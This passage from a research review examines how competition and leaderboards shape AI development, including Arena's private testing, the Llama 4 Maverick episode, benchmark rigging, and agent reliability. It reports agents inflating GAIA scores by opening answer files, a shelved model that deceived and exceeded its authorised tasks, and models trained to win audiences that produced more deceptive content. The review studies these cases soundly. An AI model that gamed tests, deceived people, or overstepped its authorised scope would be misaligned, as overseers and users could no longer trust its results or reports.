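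Large reward gaps may be less harmful when contestants can improve their work as well as their scores. In *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), contestants divide their effort between creative work, which is more productive for those with more expertise, and routine work, which raises anyone's score. Competition leads weaker contestants to do more routine work than they would alone. Concentrating rewards on top performers increases creative effort and reduces this problem. It could not do so in Chen and colleagues' game, where quality is fixed and money can buy only a better score.

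Qiu and colleagues also examined nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones and roughly the same number of routine ones. This supports the distinction between creative and routine effort, but comparing strong and weak contestants doesn't show what steeper rewards would do.

### Why a high win rate favours all-rounders

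A developer with a limited budget must also decide which abilities to improve. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study this choice when users pick a model for each task but sometimes pick the wrong one. If two models have qualities v_A and v_B on a task, users choose A with probability

exp(v_A/β) / (exp(v_A/β) + exp(v_B/β))

where β measures how unreliable the choice is. When β is close to zero, users almost always choose the better model, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. When β is 1, they choose a model that is one point better 73% of the time.

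Suppose that β is 1 and an existing model has a quality of 5 at both coding and writing. A new developer can divide a fixed number of quality points between the two tasks. Donahue and Raghavan compare budgets of 8 and 12 points, and their formulas also give the average quality users receive across both tasks.

| New model's quality at coding and writing | Its win rate | Average quality users receive |
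|---|---|---|
| No new model | – | 5.0 |
| 4 and 4 | 27% | 4.7 |
| 8 and 0 | 48% | 6.4 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 |

With 8 points, the developer wins more often by specialising, and users benefit too. With 12 points, it wins more often by spreading them evenly, although users would be much better off with a specialist. Users benefit from every point a coding specialist has, but most of its 12 points add no wins, because it already wins almost every coding task and win rate doesn't measure the margin of victory.

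In this example, the developer does best to spread its points if it has more than its rival's total of 10, and to specialise if it has fewer. When it spreads them, it copies its rival's pattern of strengths at a slightly higher level, even if that pattern is uneven. If the rival had 8 at coding and 2 at writing, a newcomer with 14 points would choose 10 and 4, which puts it 2 points ahead on each.

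Donahue and Raghavan prove that any newcomer with a large enough budget will make its win rate equal across tasks. With T tasks, a budget of 2TβL is always enough, where L is the maximum over tasks of log Σ exp(v/β) and the sum runs over the existing models. In the example, L = 5, so the theorem guarantees equal win rates for budgets of at least 20 points, although 10 points are enough.

The number of models users compare at once also matters. Suppose nine rivals each split their points 5 and 5, and users choose among all ten models. By the same formula, a newcomer does best by spreading its points only if it has more than 14.4. With 10 points, the same as each rival, it would win 47% of the time as a specialist and only 10% by matching the others. If users compare two models at a time, as on Arena, the threshold stays at 10. Pairwise votes can therefore encourage similarity even when users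 choosing from the whole market would reward a specialist.

Developers also improve models they have already released. Suppose A leads B by 7 to 5 at coding and both score 6 at writing. The table shows how much a small improvement adds, per point of quality.

| Improvement | Gain in the developer's win rate on that task | Gain in the quality users receive on it |
|---|---|---|
| A improves at coding | 0.10 | 1.09 |
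| A improves at writing | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B improves at coding | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| B improves at writing | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both developers will work on writing, where the contest is closest. Users would gain more if A worked on coding, but they would lose if B did, because they would more often choose B by mistake when A is still better. Donahue and Raghavan prove that two developers who maximise win rate always prioritise tasks in the same order, while users would want opposite orders.

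The gap is smaller when quality has a ceiling. Donahue and Raghavan simulated a strong newcomer on a 13-task benchmark with a maximum score of 10 per task. To maximise its win rate, the newcomer would score between 6.1 and 10 on every task. The newcomer that served users best would score 10 on 12 tasks and decline to answer the other one. Donahue and Raghavan propose rewarding developers both for how often users choose their answers and for the quality of the chosen answers.

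### Different methods, similar models

In Donahue and Raghavan's model, developers can turn their budgets into any mix of abilities. Real developers have different data, staff and computing equipment, so one may find coding easier to improve and another writing. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) give each developer a production function, a formula that turns its investments into abilities. Each developer then maximises its win rate minus its costs.

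Similarity between models here means *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two models have their abilities in the same proportions, even if one is better overall, and 0 if each is good only at what the other can't do. If two developers have identical production functions, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If their production functions are merely similar, they build similar models, as long as small differences between developers don't cause large changes in what they invest.

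*Comparative advantage* can keep models different. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, one developer is stronger at coding and the other at writing. Investing x in its stronger ability gives a developer log(1 + x) of that ability, while investing x in its weaker ability gives a quarter as much. Each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its stronger ability and nothing in its weaker one, and wins two thirds of comparisons on its own speciality and one third on its rival's. A small investment in the weaker ability would return only 1/36 per unit, half its cost. The developers would continue to specialise as long as each was no more than half as productive at its weaker ability as at its stronger one.

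Different methods can also lead to the same result. Another example has two kinds of investment, which could be buying human-written data and generating synthetic data. Each developer's investments affect both abilities, but in different ways.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment of the first kind | 0 | 0.518 |
| Investment of the second kind | 0.545 | 0 |
| Ability 1 (35% of the overall win rate) | 0.022 | 0.021 |
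| Ability 2 (65% of the overall win rate) | 0.326 | 0.292 |

The leaderboard gives more weight to ability 2, and each developer has a different easy way to produce it. The developers invest in completely different things, but the cosine similarity of their models is about 0.99999.

Raman and colleagues also show that developers can end up close in overall performance if those behind can still improve easily. They look for the same pattern in Arena's records. In Chen and colleagues' game, such crowding would make overtaking easier and the competition less stable.

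Raman and colleagues' game can have a stable outcome because a model's win rate rises gradually as the model improves. They show how this stability disappears when small differences in ability have a larger effect on who wins. Suppose that ability equals investment, each unit of investment costs α, and a developer that has invested d more than its rival wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−τd)), where a larger τ means a sharper comparison. When the two have invested equally, further investment raises a developer's probability of winning at a rate of τ/4 per unit. If τ is greater than 4α, this gain exceeds the cost, so each developer wants to edge ahead, and one that falls behind wants to leapfrog its rival. As τ grows, the slightly better model becomes almost certain to win, as it is in Chen and colleagues' ranking.

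It matters whether developers care about their share of votes or their rank. On Arena, a 2-point lead raises the expected win rate by only about 0.3 percentage points but can move a model up several places.

### When competition encourages difference

Manish Raghavan, one of the two researchers behind the win-rate game, had earlier found in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) that competition encourages diversity. The players in that paper are people who use AI tools to make things such as adverts or illustrations and then compete for an audience.

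Take two producers and two types of content, one worth 3 and the other worth 2. If both producers make the same type, they share its value. Both making the more valuable type would earn them 1.5 each, and either could earn 2 by switching. If each makes it with probability p, the two types are equally attractive when

3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2)

which gives p = 80%. Each producer then expects to earn 1.8. They would earn 1.9 each if both lowered p to 60%, but neither has a reason to do so alone. Raghavan proves the general pattern: more competitors, or a larger penalty for matching one, make the content more diverse, but never as diverse as would be best for everyone.

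Competition can also change which AI tool is best. Raghavan had language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%, so someone playing alone would choose Llama. When many simulated players chose between the two and split the points for matching answers, most chose Phi-3.5, because it could produce a wider range of valid answers. A developer may therefore gain by offering something other tools lack.

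Raghavan's game and the win-rate game disagree largely because they differ in what a competitor can offer and what it loses by matching a rival. Raghavan's producers each make one thing, so two who make the same thing leave the other demand unmet, whereas an AI developer can put some of its budget into every task. Matching a competitor also halves the value of the work in Raghavan's game, but on a pairwise leaderboard a copy of the strongest model ties with the original and still beats everything weaker. Raghavan suggests that asking users to choose among several answers at once might help distinctive models, because similar ones would split the votes. The calculation with nine rivals also supports this.

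Differences between users also affect which models platforms offer. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose which existing model to offer. Suppose there are two platforms and two equal groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, while model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. If both platforms offered model 2, each would earn 0.41. A platform that switched to model 1 would attract all of group A and earn 0.45, so the platforms offer different models. Now suppose model 1 scores 0.60 and 0.65, and model 2 scores 0.70 and 0.95. Each model's average score is unchanged, but both groups now prefer model 2, so both platforms offer it.

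Wei and colleagues also find that every platform may settle on the same model if one group of users is large enough. Two thirds of users is enough if the rest see no bigger difference between the models than the favourite's lead in the large group. A single overall leaderboard probably has a similar effect, because it gives every developer the same target. Separate leaderboards give developers more reason to differ. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that a developer may enter a model that cannot come first overall if it could win a narrower contest, such as one for openly released models. The other games leave out this choice by giving each developer only one model.

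### Similar abilities and shared failures

These games describe each model by its average quality and include no rare disasters. They also don't let developers choose how much a model's results vary. *Bias-Variance Games* (Feng, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2019) does allow that choice. Two firms predict what a customer wants, and the firm with the closer prediction wins the customer. A firm's errors can fall consistently on one side of the right answer (*bias*) or scatter around it (*variance*). For normally distributed errors of a given average squared size, each firm prefers variance, because scattered predictions are sometimes close enough to win. A very bad prediction loses the customer but brings no further penalty, as with a very bad result in a contest for rank.

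In Feng and colleagues' model, firms learn from separate data, so their errors are independent. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) examines firms whose errors can be correlated, and finds that they may choose simpler algorithms with less variance. Two such algorithms tend to make the same mistakes, so each firm can more easily predict the other's price and avoid being undercut. *Markets for Models* (2025) warns that results from contests may not apply to markets, where a firm might choose a biased model to keep new competitors out. Competition can therefore make firms' errors more or less alike, depending on what the firms gain from knowing each other's mistakes.

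Models with the same failure rate may fail on the same tasks or on different ones, so similar average abilities are weak evidence of shared mistakes. The two developers in Raman and colleagues' example reach almost identical profiles by different methods, so their models could have different rare flaws. A coding specialist and a writing specialist built on the same base model could share a rare flaw despite their different abilities. Failures would coincide most clearly in Wei and colleagues' game, where competing platforms may all offer the same model. Specialisation can also leave users without an alternative. Donahue and Raghavan warn that if several developers declined the same kind of task, their failures would be correlated too.

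## How AI developers behave under public ranking

Records from Arena, known in 2025 as LMArena, show what some AI developers did to raise their leaderboard rank. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. Visitors vote on these models as they do on any others, and the developer sees the scores privately.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studies 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected about 5,800 individual contests between January and March 2025 to identify models being tested under false names. They found 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from universities. Meta was testing another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they had an interest in the findings.

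### The best of 27 scores

An Arena rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. When two models are evenly matched, one Elo point changes the expected win rate by about 0.144 percentage points, and a win rate based on n votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Dividing the standard error by the change per point gives roughly 347/√n rating points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes.

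If a developer submits several identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest rating, luck alone raises that rating by the following number of points on average.

| Copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 22 points would cover more than half of the 37-point gap between first and joint 18th place in mid-November 2026.

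Developers usually test different variants, so part of the gain from picking the top scorer is real. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The best of 27 will score about 37 points above the average variant. About 24 of those points come from a better model and 13 from luck.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

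In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They did, and a 17-point gap is not unusual between two copies with about 1,000 votes each. But a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise.

The two sides disagreed more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The first figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

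LMArena's figure is close to the 14 points in the table, so it is probably a fair estimate of the gain from luck. The figure leaves out the gain from choosing among variants that really differ. LMArena considers that gain a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. This is true if what wins votes on Arena also makes a model more useful elsewhere.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

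In April 2025 Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this version was not the model Meta had released to the public.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers than its rivals. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the public version to the leaderboard, where that version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind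 in benchmark rankings*.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

This is the clearest public case of benchmark-chasing by a leading developer. A fall of 30 places is too large to blame on luck in the voting, and the change in style plausibly explains it. People who relied on the ranking got a model that voters liked less than the one Meta had advertised. The episode is not evidence that either version was more likely than the other to cause a disaster.

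### Votes as training data

Private testing also gives developers data, because those who run their own models can keep the questions users ask them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of this data and Google's 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

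LMArena disputed the estimates for open models, saying they accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and other models with public weights at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Old Arena questions are useful for training because many are repeated. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard and MMLU. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with answers judged by another AI model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

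| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result doesn't show how a model's Arena rating would change. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain. MMLU is also a narrow check, since a model could become better at helping people without learning new facts. Still, the experiment shows that developers with more Arena data can easily prepare for the kinds of questions asked on Arena.

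### What Arena changed

LMArena's first defence was that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison replied that a developer could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

The rules have since become stricter. LMArena first proposed to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule LMArena adopted on 18 September 2025 covers every model that a developer tested anonymously before release. The rule has no stated threshold for new votes. If luck inflated a model's score over its first 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 new ones removes two thirds of that inflation.

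The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a model scored before its public launch to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes it from the leaderboard. This closes the loophole that Meta used. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, of which only 47 were on an official list.

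Developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every result to be published permanently. Arena also still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help improve those models. An April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed extra contests for new and leading models. The current version no longer mentions these contests but lets Arena adjust how often each model appears.

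### Public scores and hidden tests

A held-out test can show whether a public score reflects ability, because developers can't tune their models to tasks they haven't seen. A competition for AI agents in late 2025 included such a test. The agents had to manage industrial equipment, for example by diagnosing faults and planning repairs. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), a study led by IBM, analyses the results.

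The competition attracted 149 teams, but 24 submitted an identifiable entry that scored above zero, and 11 completed both tracks. Every team used the same language model. In the planning track, teams changed the instructions for dividing a job into steps. In the execution track, the plan was fixed and teams changed how the agents carried it out. Each team could make up to 50 attempts on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios, which involved types of equipment the teams had not seen.

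| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries tested on both sets | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the entry with the highest public score fell from 72.7 to 45.5 on the hidden scenarios, while two entries with public scores of 45.5 rose to 63.6. Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores in this track "carry no signal about hidden performance".

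Thirteen entries are too few to support such a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, so public scores could have been moderately informative. The test was also short. If an agent succeeds on 54% of scenarios in the long run, its score on a set of 11 has a standard error of 15 percentage points. If the teams' agents were about equally good, chance would determine most of the ranking in both rounds, and the correlation would be close to zero even if nobody had tuned an entry to the public scenarios.

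In the planning track, the average score fell by 11 points on the hidden scenarios. This could be because teams kept their luckiest entries or tuned them too closely to the public test, but the hidden scenarios may also have been harder for planners. One entry equivalent to the organisers' starter template tied for the highest public score. Another entry with the same public score used a prompt about 12 times as long and scored 9 points higher on the hidden scenarios.

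The official ranking gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones. Patel and colleagues tried 80 other ways of weighting the results, and 56% of them produced a different winner.

The execution entries contain a small hint about tail risk. The most common design, used in 29% of the submitted programs, caught certain errors and continued with partial results instead of stopping. This makes sense in a competition where an agent that stops gets no points. In a real plant, continuing with incomplete data could do damage, but the competition did not measure such damage.

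### How much of a test to train on

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on the test itself. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to take first place. They used published results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. They repeated the calculation for each model, assuming that only its developer cheated.

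The number of subjects in which a model must improve to catch the leader depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. Suppose a model scores 60 in all 57 subjects and the leader scores 65. If the leaderboard uses average scores, the model must gain 285 points in total to catch up. A perfect score in one subject adds 40 points, so perfect scores in eight subjects are enough.

Now suppose the leaderboard averages win rates, and the model beats half of the 22 competitors in each subject while the leader beats 90%. A perfect score in one subject raises the model's win rate there by 50 percentage points and lowers the leader's by about 5. The model needs perfect scores in 42 subjects to overtake the leader, because winning a subject by a wide margin adds nothing extra to its win rate.

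The table gives the number of subjects or tasks that the median model would need.

| What decides first place | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 |
| Median score | 23 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Matching or beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 of 57 | 22 of 24 |

The calculation overstates the benefit of cheating because it assumes that training on a subject produces a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere, whereas leaked test data often helps only partly. But the median model is far from first place, and a strong contender would need to cheat much less. On MMLU, 14% of the models could have come first by training on five subjects or fewer if the leaderboard used average scores, and 5% if it used win rates.

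These estimates describe what developers could do and don't show that anyone has done it. The result also applies only to win rates on fixed tests. A developer that wants votes on Arena can raise its win rate across many kinds of question by changing the style of its model's answers, as Meta appears to have done with the experimental Llama 4 model.

### A crowded top with different strengths

The theoretical models differ on whether competition makes AI models more alike. Raman and colleagues studied this question using Arena's ratings of 422 AI models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They compared the models' ratings in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

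Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained an additional 4.8 points in that category (95% confidence interval about 2.5 to 7.1). The pattern appeared for 10 of the 12 developers with enough model releases to test.

Some of this could be *regression to the mean*, in which an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that noise in the ratings doesn't explain all of it. They also found that developers caught up mainly where their models were weak, and not simply where a rival was unusually strong. A developer with no competitors might also improve most where its models were weak, because a neglected ability is often the easiest to improve.

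The leading models have moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4, so the narrowing was not only due to a few companies releasing more models. In Chen and colleagues' game, small gaps like these make overtaking easy and encourage benchmark-chasing.

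Even so, the developers kept different strengths. Raman and colleagues removed the effects of each developer's overall quality and each category's difficulty, and found that Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belonged to a different group. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, a developer stayed above or below its expected level in every quarter. Specialisation grew and then shrank, but the models did not settle on a single pattern of strengths.

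Customers also spread out across developers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, publishes how much text each one handles. Raman and colleagues used its data to calculate the *effective number* of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as 1.9. The effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

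Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text on OpenRouter. Customers may have chosen them because they ranked highly or because they were good. In the interviews for *The Trust Paradox*, seven of eight researchers said they relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and five knew little or nothing about leaderboards.

Raman and colleagues say that their data do not establish that evaluation caused any of these changes. The data also do not cover rare failures.

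### Whether dependability has kept pace

Ratings and win rates measure how good a model's answers usually are. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* comes closer to measuring risk. Its researchers ran 15 agents repeatedly on two tests, GAIA, which sets open-ended research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They scored the agents on 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way each time it does a task;
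- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- robustness, or whether it copes with technical faults and reworded instructions;
- safety, or whether it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the highest possible score, so this measure can make weak agents look better than they are.

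The overall reliability figures equal the average of the first three groups. Safety has its own score and does not affect the overall one.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Eighth most reliable | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
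| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The researchers conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy has climbed steadily. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models they tested, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. By early October 2026, Arena was already ranking the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

Progress in accuracy and progress in reliability are hard to compare, because the scales differ and most agents were already close to the maximum for robustness. One way is to measure how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The most accurate agent's shortfall is 76% smaller than the least accurate agent's in accuracy, and 52% smaller in reliability. Reliability does seem to lag, but by less than it appears to from the raw scores.

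More accurate agents were also generally more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15. If developers had raised accuracy by making their agents erratic, the link would probably be much weaker. Slow progress on consistency fits Holmström's warning about neglected tasks, since most leaderboards don't reward consistency. Consistency may also just be harder to improve. The Princeton researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from one attempt to the next.

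The newest agents broke rules much less often, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. A test like this can reveal frequent mistakes but would probably miss very rare disasters.

The researchers also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA. The answers were in a folder that agents could open, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that held a copy of the test. An agent can therefore inflate its score without any developer intending it. The researchers have since blocked these routes.

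In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks agents by how often they take unauthorised actions or falsely report finishing a task. The index is too new to show a trend, but it could eventually provide the record of harmful behaviour that leaderboards have lacked.

### Safety commitments when rivals move first

Developers' policies on severe risks show more directly how rivals affect safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company must do before releasing a model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

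OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The third condition makes the most sense for deliberate misuse, because someone who can already get dangerous help from one unprotected system gains little from a second. The argument is weaker for accidents, because each new system can fail in its own way. The framework also covers AI systems that improve themselves, and a rival's carelessness with such a system would not make OpenAI's own safer.

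If every developer adopted such a clause, one company's decision to drop its safeguards could lead the others to weaken theirs. Each might remain a little safer than the last, but all would become less safe at the same time, so competition would lead directly to correlated tail risk. The clause's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI's leadership has the final say on its safeguards.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so a theory of relative rewards predicts that such promises will not last. But a company could also drop the promise because it believes that pausing alone would not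 make the world safer. The decision fits both explanations, and neither requires a leaderboard, since competition for customers and investors would be enough to discourage pausing alone.

OpenAI went against the prediction in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks in the model. The delay put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Arena's changelog for September and October lists new models from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

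The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release for safety, even in a close race. It is weaker evidence about how developers handle the risk of hidden disasters, because OpenAI's tests had already found the problem, and customers would probably have noticed a model that deceived them or exceeded its instructions. Competitive pressure can have more influence when a failure is too rare for either tests or customers to find before the release.

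## Tests of AI agents competing against one another

Competition can affect an AI agent during training, when a program compares its answers and reinforces the better ones, or in use, when the agent reacts to its rivals. Most experiments with competing agents keep the reward for rank fixed, so they can show how agents behave in a contest but not how much of that behaviour the ranking causes.

### What comparing answers does in training

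Group relative policy optimisation subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, which looks like a contest between answers. On its own, this subtraction doesn't change what a model learns on average. Suppose the model gives answer a with probability π(a), and the answer scores r(a). Training tries to raise the expected score, Σ π(a) r(a). The direction that raises it fastest is the *policy gradient*,

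∇ Σ π(a) r(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a).

Now subtract a number b from every score, where b does not depend on which answer the model gave. This changes the gradient by

−b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = −b ∇ Σ π(a) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The subtraction only makes training less noisy, because it removes common shocks such as a hard question.

The group's average includes each answer's own score, so it isn't quite independent of that answer. In a group of G independent answers, this shortens the expected gradient by a fraction 1/G without changing its direction. With eight answers, the expected step is seven eighths as long as it would otherwise be.

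Rewarding only the best answer can change the direction, and so can the method's other step, dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example of a hidden disaster, the careful policy always scores 0.9, while the risky one scores 1 but loses 5,000 points one time in 1,000. Suppose a group has four answers from each policy.

| Training signal | Average signal for a risky answer minus that for a careful one | Policy that training favours |
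|---|---|---|
| Score minus the group's average | −4.9 | Careful |
| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | +1.99 | Risky |
| 1 for the best answer (shared if tied), 0 for the rest | +0.25 | Risky |

The three signals use different units, so only their signs are comparable. In 99.6% of groups no answer fails, and risky answers score just 0.1 more than careful ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 turns this into a signal of +1 for each risky answer and −1 for each careful one. When an answer fails, the standard deviation jumps to about 1,654, and the division shrinks a loss of 5,000 points to a signal of −2.65. No answer in a group of G can be more than √(G − 1) standard deviations below the average, however much it loses. The division therefore limits the penalty for a disaster, as a prize for rank does.

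An even gamble, equally likely to gain or lose 10 points, still gets no advantage from the division. The problem arises only with rare, very large losses that the grader scores very low. A grader that marks answers right or wrong gives every failure the same score. With such a grader and large groups, the division makes a question the model gets right 99% of the time count about five times as much as one it gets right half the time, which encourages the model to eliminate its last few failures. But a group of eight answers to the easier question contains no failure 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that group.

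### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and another language model played the people choosing between their texts. One training method kept the text that the audience preferred and discarded the alternatives, much like the last row of the table above. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons.

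| Contest | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Harmful content increased even though El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The percentages are relative to the original rates, so disinformation on social media nearly tripled but could still have appeared in only a small share of posts.

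This experiment comes closer than most to changing the incentive itself, because it compares models before and after training to win. But it does not compare them with models trained to earn a high rating from the same audience without competing. Those models might have learned to exaggerate just as much, since exaggeration appeals to an audience with or without a rival. The harm was also frequent enough to count, so the results provide little evidence about rare disasters.

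Agents can also learn from winners without further training. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, had agents compete for the top place in search results. Four or five agents each rewrote a document over 30 rounds, and after each round they saw how a hidden formula had ranked the documents. The winning documents became more alike from round to round, and so did the top two documents within a round. In contests between agents based on Google's Gemma 2, eventually only about half the documents were distinct and the rest were copies.

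The agents herded, but for a different reason than the bank managers in Albuquerque and colleagues' model. The agents didn't know what the formula rewarded, and the winning document was their best clue. A trailing competitor who wants to be different in the hope of getting lucky may still gain more by copying what works.

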